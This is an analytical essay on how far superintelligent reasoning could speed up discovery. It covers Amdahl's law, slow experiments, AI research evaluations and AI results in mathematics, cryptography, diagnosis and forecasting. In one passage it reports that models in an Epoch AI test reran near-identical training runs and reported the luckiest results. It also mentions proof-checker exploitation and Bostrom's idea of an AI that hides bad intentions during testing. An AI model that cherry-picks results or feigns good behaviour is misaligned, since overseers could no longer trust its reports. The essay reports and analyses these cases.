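In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to a shopping trip that takes three hours, two of them on horseback. Suppose a fraction p of the time goes on something that becomes s times faster. The whole trip then becomes faster by a factor of

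S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Here p is 2/3. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, so the trip takes 72 minutes and is 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would leave the hour in the shop, so the trip can never be more than three times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

Covid vaccines show how small p can be. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020. Two days later the American company Moderna and government scientists had settled on the design of a vaccine, which regulators authorised on 18 December. Those two days were about 0.6 per cent of the time from genome to authorisation, so an instant design would have saved almost no time. Nearly all the rest went on manufacturing, testing and review, which also involved thinking, but much of that time was spent waiting.

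Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a clever shopper would also find ways to spend less time in the shop. If the slow part becomes k times as fast, the formula becomes S = 1/((1 − p)/k + p/s). With instant travel, a shopper who chose items 3.3 times as fast would finish the whole trip ten times as fast.

A week spent waiting for cells to grow would seem like 190 years to a civilisation of brilliant people who thought 10,000 times faster than we do. They could spend all that time deciding which experiment to do next and how to learn the most from it.

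### How much the slow part can shrink

Sometimes earlier observations contain the answer. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in only two days because scientists had spent years studying a related virus, MERS, and had learned how to hold its spike protein in the shape a vaccine needs. A better mind might have learned more from that research, but only after someone had done it.

Simulation can also replace experiments, as Yudkowsky and Soares note about AI systems that learn to control robots. In 2018 OpenAI researchers gave a program about 100 years of simulated practice at turning a block in a robot hand, which took about 50 hours of computing. A program that practised in a single fixed simulation usually failed with the real hand. The researchers had much more success when they varied the friction, weights and other quantities they could not measure exactly, so that the program learned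 to cope with many possible hands. But nobody can simulate a patient nearly as accurately as a block and a robot hand, because physicists understand blocks and fingers very well.

A faster test can also save time, but people have to know that it agrees with the slow one. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. Doctors can check within days whether a drug suppresses irregular heartbeats, whereas counting deaths takes months or years. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients on two of the drugs died over an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. A better reasoner might have distrusted the fast test, but somebody still had to count deaths to find out that the drugs were killing people.

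Running tests in parallel has worked well. In March 2020 British researchers began RECOVERY, a trial that compared several Covid treatments with the same group of patients on usual care. In about three months they found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, and that hydroxychloroquine did not help. More parallel testing could not have produced these results in less than 28 days, because the researchers were counting deaths over that period.

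Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest ordering a single bacterium that makes every drug a researcher wants to try, instead of ordering each drug separately. Chemists already test many compounds at once. In 2009 a team at GlaxoSmithKline described a mixture of 800 million compounds, each tagged with its own piece of DNA. They could add a protein, wash away the compounds that did not stick to it, and read the tags to identify the rest. This makes the early search for a drug much faster, but it shows only which compounds stick to a protein, and most drugs that reach human trials still fail.

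According to Amodei, clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The arithmetic supports this. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drug's benefit at the usual significance level, a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the average benefit divided by the standard deviation among patients. Each group needs about 1,600 patients if d is 0.1, but only 64 if d is 0.5. A superintelligence that designed much better drugs could therefore test them in much smaller trials. But it would still have to wait to see whether an anti-ageing drug made people live longer.

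People can also avoid waiting for a result by preparing for several possible ones, as the engineers of the NTS-2 satellite did when they were unsure about relativity. In 2020 the US government paid companies to manufacture several Covid vaccines before anyone knew which would work. This saved months, but it depended more on spending billions of dollars than on cleverness.

Space probes are another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples. Because a second attempt is so expensive, engineers pack a probe with instruments they can use in new ways from Earth. When the Galileo probe's main antenna failed to open in 1991, engineers sent the probe new software that compressed its data, and the mission still achieved about 70 per cent of its scientific goals.

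The two Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976, show how such preparation can fail. Each carried three experiments to look for life. One experiment gave the result its designers expected from living things, but a separate instrument, which heated the soil, found no organic molecules that scientists could attribute to Mars. In 2008 another lander found that Martian soil contains perchlorates, salts that can destroy organic molecules when heated. The Viking designers had prepared for many outcomes but did not know about the perchlorates, and the discovery that helped explain their results came 32 years after the landings.

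### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, measures research productivity by dividing a technology's rate of improvement by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a continuous growth rate of 35 per cent a year. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so each researcher's contribution to growth fell by about 6.8 per cent a year.

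Thorstad uses these figures in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) to argue that self-improving machines would probably not improve explosively. If every advance makes the next one harder, a machine that gets better at research may still not improve itself any faster.

Whether growth speeds up when machines do the research depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose a technology at level A grows at a rate proportional to R/A^β, where R is the amount of research and β measures how fast the difficulty rises. For computer chips, β is about 6.8/35, or 0.2. Now suppose machines do all the research, and the amount they do rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(1−β), so growth speeds up if β is less than 1, even though each unit of research achieves less and less, and slows down if β is more than 1.

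The chip figures alone do not support Thorstad's conclusion. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole American economy, a β of about 3, supports it much better. Nobody knows the value of β for intelligence, or whether machines' research would rise in proportion to their intelligence.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, offer a different reply in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the total amount of thinking done by AI systems grows about 25-fold a year. They argue that such growth could more than offset the rising difficulty of research and produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

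Based on the chip figures, research effort would have to rise tenfold at once and then almost double every year for chips to improve at ten times the historical pace. After a decade, effort would be about 9,000 times its starting level. Effort that grew 25-fold a year would pass that level within three years.

However, Bloom and colleagues measured effort in chip research by dividing research spending by skilled workers' wages. Their "researchers" therefore include laboratories and equipment, which in the past grew along with the number of people. We can't tell from these data what 9,000 times as much thinking would achieve with the same laboratories. If experiments took up even a tenth of the time and did not get faster, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to tenfold.

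### Measurements from AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measured how far good judgement can replace experiments in AI research. It used eight problems, such as choosing the training data for a language model. A model or a human expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt could use one powerful graphics chip for 40 hours. At least two of the 24 experts tried each problem, and the best expert attempt was the standard for comparison.

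Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as these experts. On average, it would need about 17 hours of computing to match a score that took an expert 40 hours. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it is fairly certain that the model was more efficient, but not by how much. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

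Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether the same model did better if it thought more. Opus 5.0, an earlier model, could normally wait without doing anything while an experiment ran. In a modified version, it had to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could wait, unless the experiment finished sooner. It often used the time to predict results and to decide when it would abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

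A researcher who can predict the result of an experiment does not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of assuming that each score will equal the last and the highest accuracy that random variation allows.

Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the final submissions, and it found none with a component new to the published literature. The human experts' submissions contained no new components either, so the problems may not have required much originality.

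*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of originality by the research group Epoch AI. Two models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips but no internet access. The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, or 15 per cent after allowing for its longer running time. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

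Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest results. The extra experiments did not help, because the models used them to make a useless method look good. Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper still did not match its results, so it was hard to carry out a good idea as well as to have one.

The comparison sets a high bar for the models in one respect, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, and many human attempts to invent one fail. But other evidence also suggests that models are much better at refining methods than at inventing them. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models made 153 attempts to speed up the training of a small language model, some lasting eight days, and none produced a fundamentally new method.

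Progress on ordinary research work has been faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate varied greatly with the type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the complex code that runs finished models.

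Amdahl's law limits how much a success rate of 46 per cent could speed up the work as a whole. If all the tasks took equally long, the agents finished theirs instantly, and people did the rest at their usual speed, the work would go only 1.85 times as fast. People would also need time to find out which tasks the agents had got wrong, which would reduce the gain.

### Why biology may be different

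Thinking can replace experiments more easily in AI research than in most fields, because AI experiments are themselves computations. Researchers can copy an experiment exactly, stop it at any point, inspect every number inside it, and speed it up by buying better chips. Biologists can do little to speed up human cells, which typically take about a day to divide, or mice, which take about ten weeks to produce a new generation.

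Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with a clear score that usually took less than ten minutes to calculate. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, though with so few problems this could be chance. Biologists often lack a clear score. They can measure whether a drug sticks to a protein or shrinks a tumour in a mouse, but they want to know whether it helps patients.

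On the other hand, good judgement saves more time when experiments are slow. Suppose a project needs ten animal studies in sequence, each lasting a year. A researcher who was 2.3 times as efficient would finish in four to five years instead of ten, a far greater saving than 23 hours on a graphics chip. Nobody knows whether the models' advantage would extend to biology. Someone could test this by giving AI systems and biologists the same budget at a contract laboratory, but each attempt would take months or years.

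## What AI systems have done that human experts could not

Biologists would have to wait months or years for the result of such a test, but AI systems have already competed with human experts at many other tasks. If a machine beats the best people at a task, they were at least that far from the best possible performance. How much a result shows depends on who the people were, how hard they had tried, what help the system had and how its answer was verified. Experts had not done the things described here, though they might have with more time.

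### Games

Chess programs overtook people in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½, and they have become much stronger since. Magnus Carlsen's highest Elo rating was 2882, and the strongest programs are rated around 3600, although the two scales don't match exactly because programs now play mostly against each other. A player rated d points below an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game. With a rating gap of 700, Carlsen could expect to score 1.7 points in 100 games, which is equivalent to three or four draws and no wins.

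Go is a better test of what human study had achieved, because people have played it for more than 2,000 years. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (David Silver and colleagues, 2017) reported that after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. It rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals had developed over centuries, then abandoned some for sequences nobody had known.

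Before AlphaGo, professional Go players could not tell how far they were from the best possible play, because their opponents had learned the same mistakes. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. Move quality hardly changed until AlphaGo appeared, then rose. Experts who have stopped improving may therefore still be far below the limit of what is possible.

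A program can also be far better than people on average and still have a weakness they can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games by luring KataGo into a losing pattern that a beginner might have noticed. A good amateur then learned the trick and beat such programs without a computer's help.

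### Fluids that reach infinite speed

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents had solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called this a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison fits in one way, because a machine had succeeded at something that people considered a peak of human thought. But a chess program gains less and less as it approaches perfect play, and mathematics has no such limit because there are always more theorems to prove.

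The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question of whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. No real fluid can reach infinite speed, so if a flow in the equations did, they would no longer describe the fluid at that point.

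OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that a fluid's velocity can grow without limit when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin strand. It shrinks as it speeds up, so its energy stays finite. Several terms in the equation grow without limit, but they almost cancel, so the force stays finite.

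The agents were copies of an unreleased model that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send one another messages. Staff asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved an easier version of the problem, for a fluid with no viscosity or outside force (the Euler equations). Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. A group of about 10,000 agents finished 88 hours after the launch. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

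If all 10,000 agents worked the full 88 hours, they put in about 440 working years. The company put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). This effort resembles Bostrom's collective superintelligence more than a single mind with thoughts no human could have.

People also influenced the work from outside. OpenAI began its work because of an exaggerated rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour was about Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had actually solved the version of the Euler problem with an outside force. They had used AI heavily, but the basic approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026) explains that it adds small, rapid ripples to a flow. The slower motion amplifies these ripples until they take over, and then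 the next ones can be added. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work. It thinks anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have improved its models, but cannot rule this out. The programmer Simon Willison wonders whether knowing that a solution exists is now enough to set off a search costing millions.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result, in which a fluid reaches infinite speed with no outside force. They too relied heavily on AI and had a computer check the proof in Lean. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they followed one of the routes mathematicians had expected to work. The method is to build an approximate solution by computer, one that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and then prove that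 an exact solution lies nearby. Human experts therefore knew of a promising route but had not managed to complete it.

Neither proof gives anyone much new power over fluids. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their simulations work, so an answer would not radically change those simulations.

### The Riemann hypothesis

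The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that every zero of this function, apart from some well-understood ones, has a real part of exactly ½. If so, the prime numbers cannot be distributed very irregularly. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula overestimates the count by 38,263. The hypothesis implies that the error is at most about 1.1 million.

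In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had shown that at least 67.2 per cent of zeros obey it, up from the previous lower bound of 41.6 per cent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. By October AI had proved a weaker version, and human experts had worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

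*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's own account, in which he and Claude both played important parts. Alpöge was working on combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. For example, it proposed a chain of about √X steps for studying the primes up to X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that the work took months of expert guidance.

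The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Someone who read a line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half to get through it. Volunteers nonetheless confirmed it within about a day, as Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes. They made four checks:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already examined it, because it was part of Lean's standard mathematical library.
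2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools confirmed this.
4. Every step is valid. Several separate checking programs agreed, including two with mathematical proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

The last check mattered because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, though he had never seen an agent do this without being asked. He had only just created one of the two proven checkers when the Riemann proof appeared.

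Nobody yet understands the whole argument. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which is why Alpöge released only the code. He expects that mathematicians will simplify it greatly. If they can, this case will support Deutsch's view that people can understand whatever a machine discovers.

People also may not have needed AI to prove the hypothesis. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released a 940-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo says it is far from ready, and readers using AI models reported problems within hours. If he can repair it, an unaided person will have come close at almost the same time. Even so, mathematicians had failed for 167 years, and Claude and Alpöge succeeded without any new observations. Their success is the best evidence so far that better reasoning can keep producing discoveries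 where the best human reasoning has stalled.

### How often AI solves open problems

Two famous successes do not show how often AI succeeds. In 2025 mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system slightly improved the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said an expert might have found any one of these results in a few months.

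OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was much more impressive. It contained 372 results on open problems, almost all from one agent with one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, say the model tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9 per cent. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6 per cent of the problems tried. Very roughly, each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

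Only 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI withdrew three results and repaired 14 others within days. Leech and colleagues consider such corrections normal at the frontier of mathematics. Some of the problems may have stayed open because few people had worked on them. A mathematician's time costs far more than the computing did, so a machine can find many results that people missed without being better than them at any single problem.

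### Old codes and old secrets

Cryptographers have good reason to look for mistakes in widely used systems, since a mistake could expose many secrets. RSA, which dates from 1977, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers multiplied together to make a public key. Nobody has proved that this must be difficult, but people trust RSA because experts have failed to find a fast method.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA within weeks. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), one gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking many such keys together. US government standards ruled out new signatures with keys this short after 2013, so experts already expected them to fail eventually.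 But experts had studied RSA for nearly half a century without noticing these weaknesses, which is a reason to give less weight to human failure to find flaws as evidence that a system is secure.

A Claude model made a different kind of discovery by finding the source of the "seed" numbers behind some standard curves in elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the internet. The US National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic reported that the model had taken under half an hour to trace them to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. People looking for the source had relied on an agency employee's memory that the seeds came from a joke phrase.

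Anyone can easily check this answer by running the generator and seeing whether it produces the seeds. Each seed has 160 bits, so the chance that a wrong guess would reproduce one is about 1 in 10⁴⁸. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer, reproduced the result. But far fewer people had worked on this puzzle than on RSA or the Riemann hypothesis, so solving it is weaker evidence about the limits of human ability.

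### Diagnosis and photographs

In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft compared its AI system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both had to ask questions and order tests before naming a disease. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

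The system's lead was large, but it was over individual generalists, who in practice would ask a specialist about a baffling patient. The journal's cases also have known answers only because other doctors, often with a pathologist's help, eventually solved them. The study therefore shows that there is room to improve on one doctor with a reference library, but it gives much less evidence of room to improve on the medical profession as a whole. The system's lead was also smaller on the ordinary cases, as one would expect if much of its advantage came from knowing about rare diseases.

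Guessing where someone took a photograph is similar, because the evidence is messy but the right answer is known. Lukas Haas and colleagues trained a system called PIGEON on pictures from 100,000 locations. *PIGEON* (2023) reports that the system named the right country 92 per cent of the time and beat Rainbolt, the expert whose guesses seemed like magic, in all six matches.

General-purpose models soon learned to do this too. The writer Scott Alexander tested OpenAI's o3 in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (2025). The model correctly placed a picture of rocks near a particular village in the mountains of Nepal, and recognised a nearly featureless plain on the border of Texas and New Mexico. It failed on a close-up of some grass, perhaps because the picture contained too little information for anyone to place it. A month later, the investigative group Bellingcat tested 20 models on 25 of its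 staff's travel photographs in *Have LLMs Finally Mastered Geolocation?* (2025). The best models did better than Google's image search, though even they sometimes gave confident but wrong answers.

### Forecasting

Forecasting directly tests the claim that human experts are already near the limit of possible performance. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that much of the error in such tasks comes from the world's unpredictability and not from flaws in human thinking. The persuasion experiments described earlier do not test the prediction about persuasion, because they measured political opinions and not whether people would act against their own interests.

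The best possible forecast can still be wrong much of the time. If a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning, given everything anyone could know, a perfect forecaster would say 70 per cent, and the candidate would still lose three times in ten. On the forecasting site Metaculus, one forecaster's lead over another on a question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. In such cases, someone who said 80 per cent would trail the perfect forecaster by only about 2.8 points per question on average, while someone who said 39 per cent would trail by about 20.

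In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters led a team of the best AI systems on Metaculus by 20 points per question. According to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), the gap had fallen to 0.26 points, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. It had been similarly small in the spring. Each team had ten members.

AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won it before. But the people in the Cup competed as individuals, and luck strongly affects who wins a single contest. The comparison between teams is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

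Their forecasting prediction has barely held so far. They would expect AI to catch up with professionals and then stop. Two seasons of near-ties fit that, but the results would look much the same if AI were on its way to overtaking professionals. The prediction would be wrong if AI teams led professional teams by several points over the next few seasons, though a lead of a fraction of a point would be hard to call meaningful.

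Human forecasters could also have done much better on at least one question in 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that expert forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. A week before the Riemann proof, Metaculus forecasters expected a proof in about 2035. AI did no better: according to Mowshowitz, Claude gave a chance of 0.05 per cent for a 40-day window. One surprise does not show that a forecast was unreasonable, because events with a 10 per cent chance happen one time in ten. But a few people at Anthropic knew how far the work had got, so better information could have produced a better forecast.

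### Where the gains are largest

The size of AI's lead varies greatly between tasks:

| Task | People in the comparison | Result | How people check an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | World champions | AI wins almost every game | Play the game |
| Mathematical proof | Everyone who had tried | AI helped to solve two very famous problems | A computer checks each step |
| Source of the curve seeds | Interested cryptographers | AI found it in half an hour | Run the generator |
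| Hard diagnoses | Individual generalists | 83% against 36% | Compare with the known diagnosis |
| Locating photographs | Expert players | AI wins | Compare with the known location |
| Forecasting | A team of ten professionals | Tie | Wait for the event |

In this list, AI has gained most where the rules are exact and answers are easy to check. Easy checking lets developers train a model on millions of problems by rewarding right answers, and it lets the finished model try many solutions and keep one that works. A system that solves a problem once in 1,000 independent attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 10,000, and a proof checker can then pick out the correct solution. If a system makes 10,000 different forecasts of an election, nobody can identify the best one until the votes are counted.

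For AI to outperform human experts, exact rules seem to matter less than a large supply of known answers. No exact theory connects a photograph of a hillside with its location, or a list of symptoms with a disease, but an AI system can learn from many solved examples of each. AI can also beat experts at tasks that involve luck and hidden information. In January 2017 Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and beat them decisively. A computer can play millions of poker hands in a short time and learn from the results, which isn't possible when forecasting events that can't be rerun, such as elections.

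Easy checking is not enough, however, since it has not yet made models good at inventing new methods in AI research. It would also count against the pattern if AI systems clearly outperformed professional forecasting teams or could reliably talk trained people into harming themselves. So would a long failure to solve the remaining Millennium problems despite much better models, since those problems have exact rules and answers a computer can check.

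Even if the pattern holds, it may reflect how developers train current systems rather than how much room for improvement each task has. Models learn fastest where developers can reward correct answers, so they would surpass human experts there first even if forecasting had as much room for improvement as mathematics. Separating the two explanations would require an independent estimate of the best possible forecast, which nobody has.

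### What present systems show about a superintelligence

Results from present AI systems are much better evidence that there is room to exceed human experts than that there isn't. A superintelligence could presumably do at least as well as a machine that has beaten the best people, and it might also succeed where present machines have failed or only tied. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents tried every open Millennium problem, including the Riemann hypothesis, and solved only Navier–Stokes, though staff soon took them off the others. Eleven weeks later, Claude and Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the September failure had not shown that the problem was beyond AI.

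People disagree about how far such successes will spread. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research itself. Williams thinks the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The diagnosis and geolocation results are some evidence against this, because neither task is abstract. But both tasks, like mathematics, have many known answers to learn from.

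Yudkowsky's phrase also leaves out how quickly tests can be run. Clinical trials are definite tests too, but a machine can learn far less from a few slow trials than from millions of quick checks on proofs.

These results bear mostly on discovery, which is one of the four questions about whether a superintelligence could do something. The mathematicians' agents needed computers and a library, but no laboratory, raw materials or permission from a regulator. Nobody was trying to stop the machines from succeeding, except in the games.

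## How to tell a supported claim from speculation

Volunteers could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, but nobody can test a superintelligence, because none exists. Claims about what one could do therefore have to rest on indirect evidence, which is especially hard to gather for claims about danger.

### Why arguments about danger are hard to test

Nielsen describes three paradoxes facing anyone who argues that a superintelligence could destroy humanity. The most convincing argument would be a detailed plan that works, but publishing one would create the very danger at issue. For example, few readers will be convinced by a writer who only suggests that a superintelligence might find a cheap recipe for an antimatter bomb, but printing the recipe would convince everyone and put them in danger. Nielsen understands why critics complain that such warnings are vague, but thinks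 the vagueness is worth preserving.

A convincing warning can also prevent the disaster it predicts. If physicists had shown around 1940 that a nuclear explosion would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build the bomb. Similarly, chemists warned in the 1970s that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the worst damage never happened. Someone who looked only at the outcome might conclude that the chemists had exaggerated.

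If a human can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding that route did not take superhuman intelligence. So a detailed human-written scenario can never show what only a superintelligence could think of.

Nielsen points out that these paradoxes exist whether or not the danger is real, and that they hinder both sides. Physicists quickly agreed that moving clocks run slow, because they could not explain their observations otherwise. In the argument over AI, people rarely change their minds about the main question, and many seem to believe what their friends believe.

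The third paradox is weaker than it looks, because people can name a result without knowing how to reach it. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, so anyone since then could have claimed that a machine would prove it and waited to see. The other two paradoxes hardly affect harmless feats such as making a better solar cell, which nobody has to keep secret or would try to prevent. We can therefore learn a good deal about the powers of advanced AI from harmless tasks, though not how it would fare against people trying to stop it.

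### Could anything show the claims to be false?

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compares Bostrom's reasoning about AI with sceptical theism. Some philosophers argue that a good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering, such as that of a deer burning in a forest fire that nobody sees. Sceptical theists answer that the suffering may only seem pointless, because God may have reasons that humans cannot grasp. According to Danaher, Bostrom similarly argues that if an AI always behaved well during years of testing in a sealed environment, this would not show that it was safe, because a clever AI with bad intentions would also behave well until it no longer had to.

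Critics of sceptical theism say it proves too much. A believer who finds an injured child in the woods could not know whether to help, since the child's suffering might serve some hidden good. Danaher sees a similar problem for Bostrom. By Bostrom's reasoning, a self-driving car might already be a superintelligence pretending to be stupid. Readers can conclude that the argument is absurd or that people should worry even more than Bostrom does. Danaher leaves that choice open and asks what standard people should use for claims about what a superintelligence could do.

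Danaher's example is about motives, but the same question arises about abilities, because people can defend any claim about what a superintelligence could do by saying it would think of something else. As Danaher notes, though, a superintelligence isn't supposed to have unlimited power like God, so physics and mathematics can still refute some claims about it.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues more bluntly that the method of Yudkowsky and Soares is closer to theology than to science. Its three authors founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They ask for a theory that also predicts something about earlier systems, so that it could be proved wrong without evidence from an actual superintelligence. They write that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe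 this without specific evidence.

When the essay by Barnett and colleagues appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that some dangers would only show up in very capable systems, and that logical arguments count as well as experiments. Another wished the critics had answered the best version of the argument, not only the one in the book. Both replies are reasonable, but a logical argument supports its conclusion only as well as its premises are supported, and premises about what a mind could do with cells or people need evidence from cells and people.

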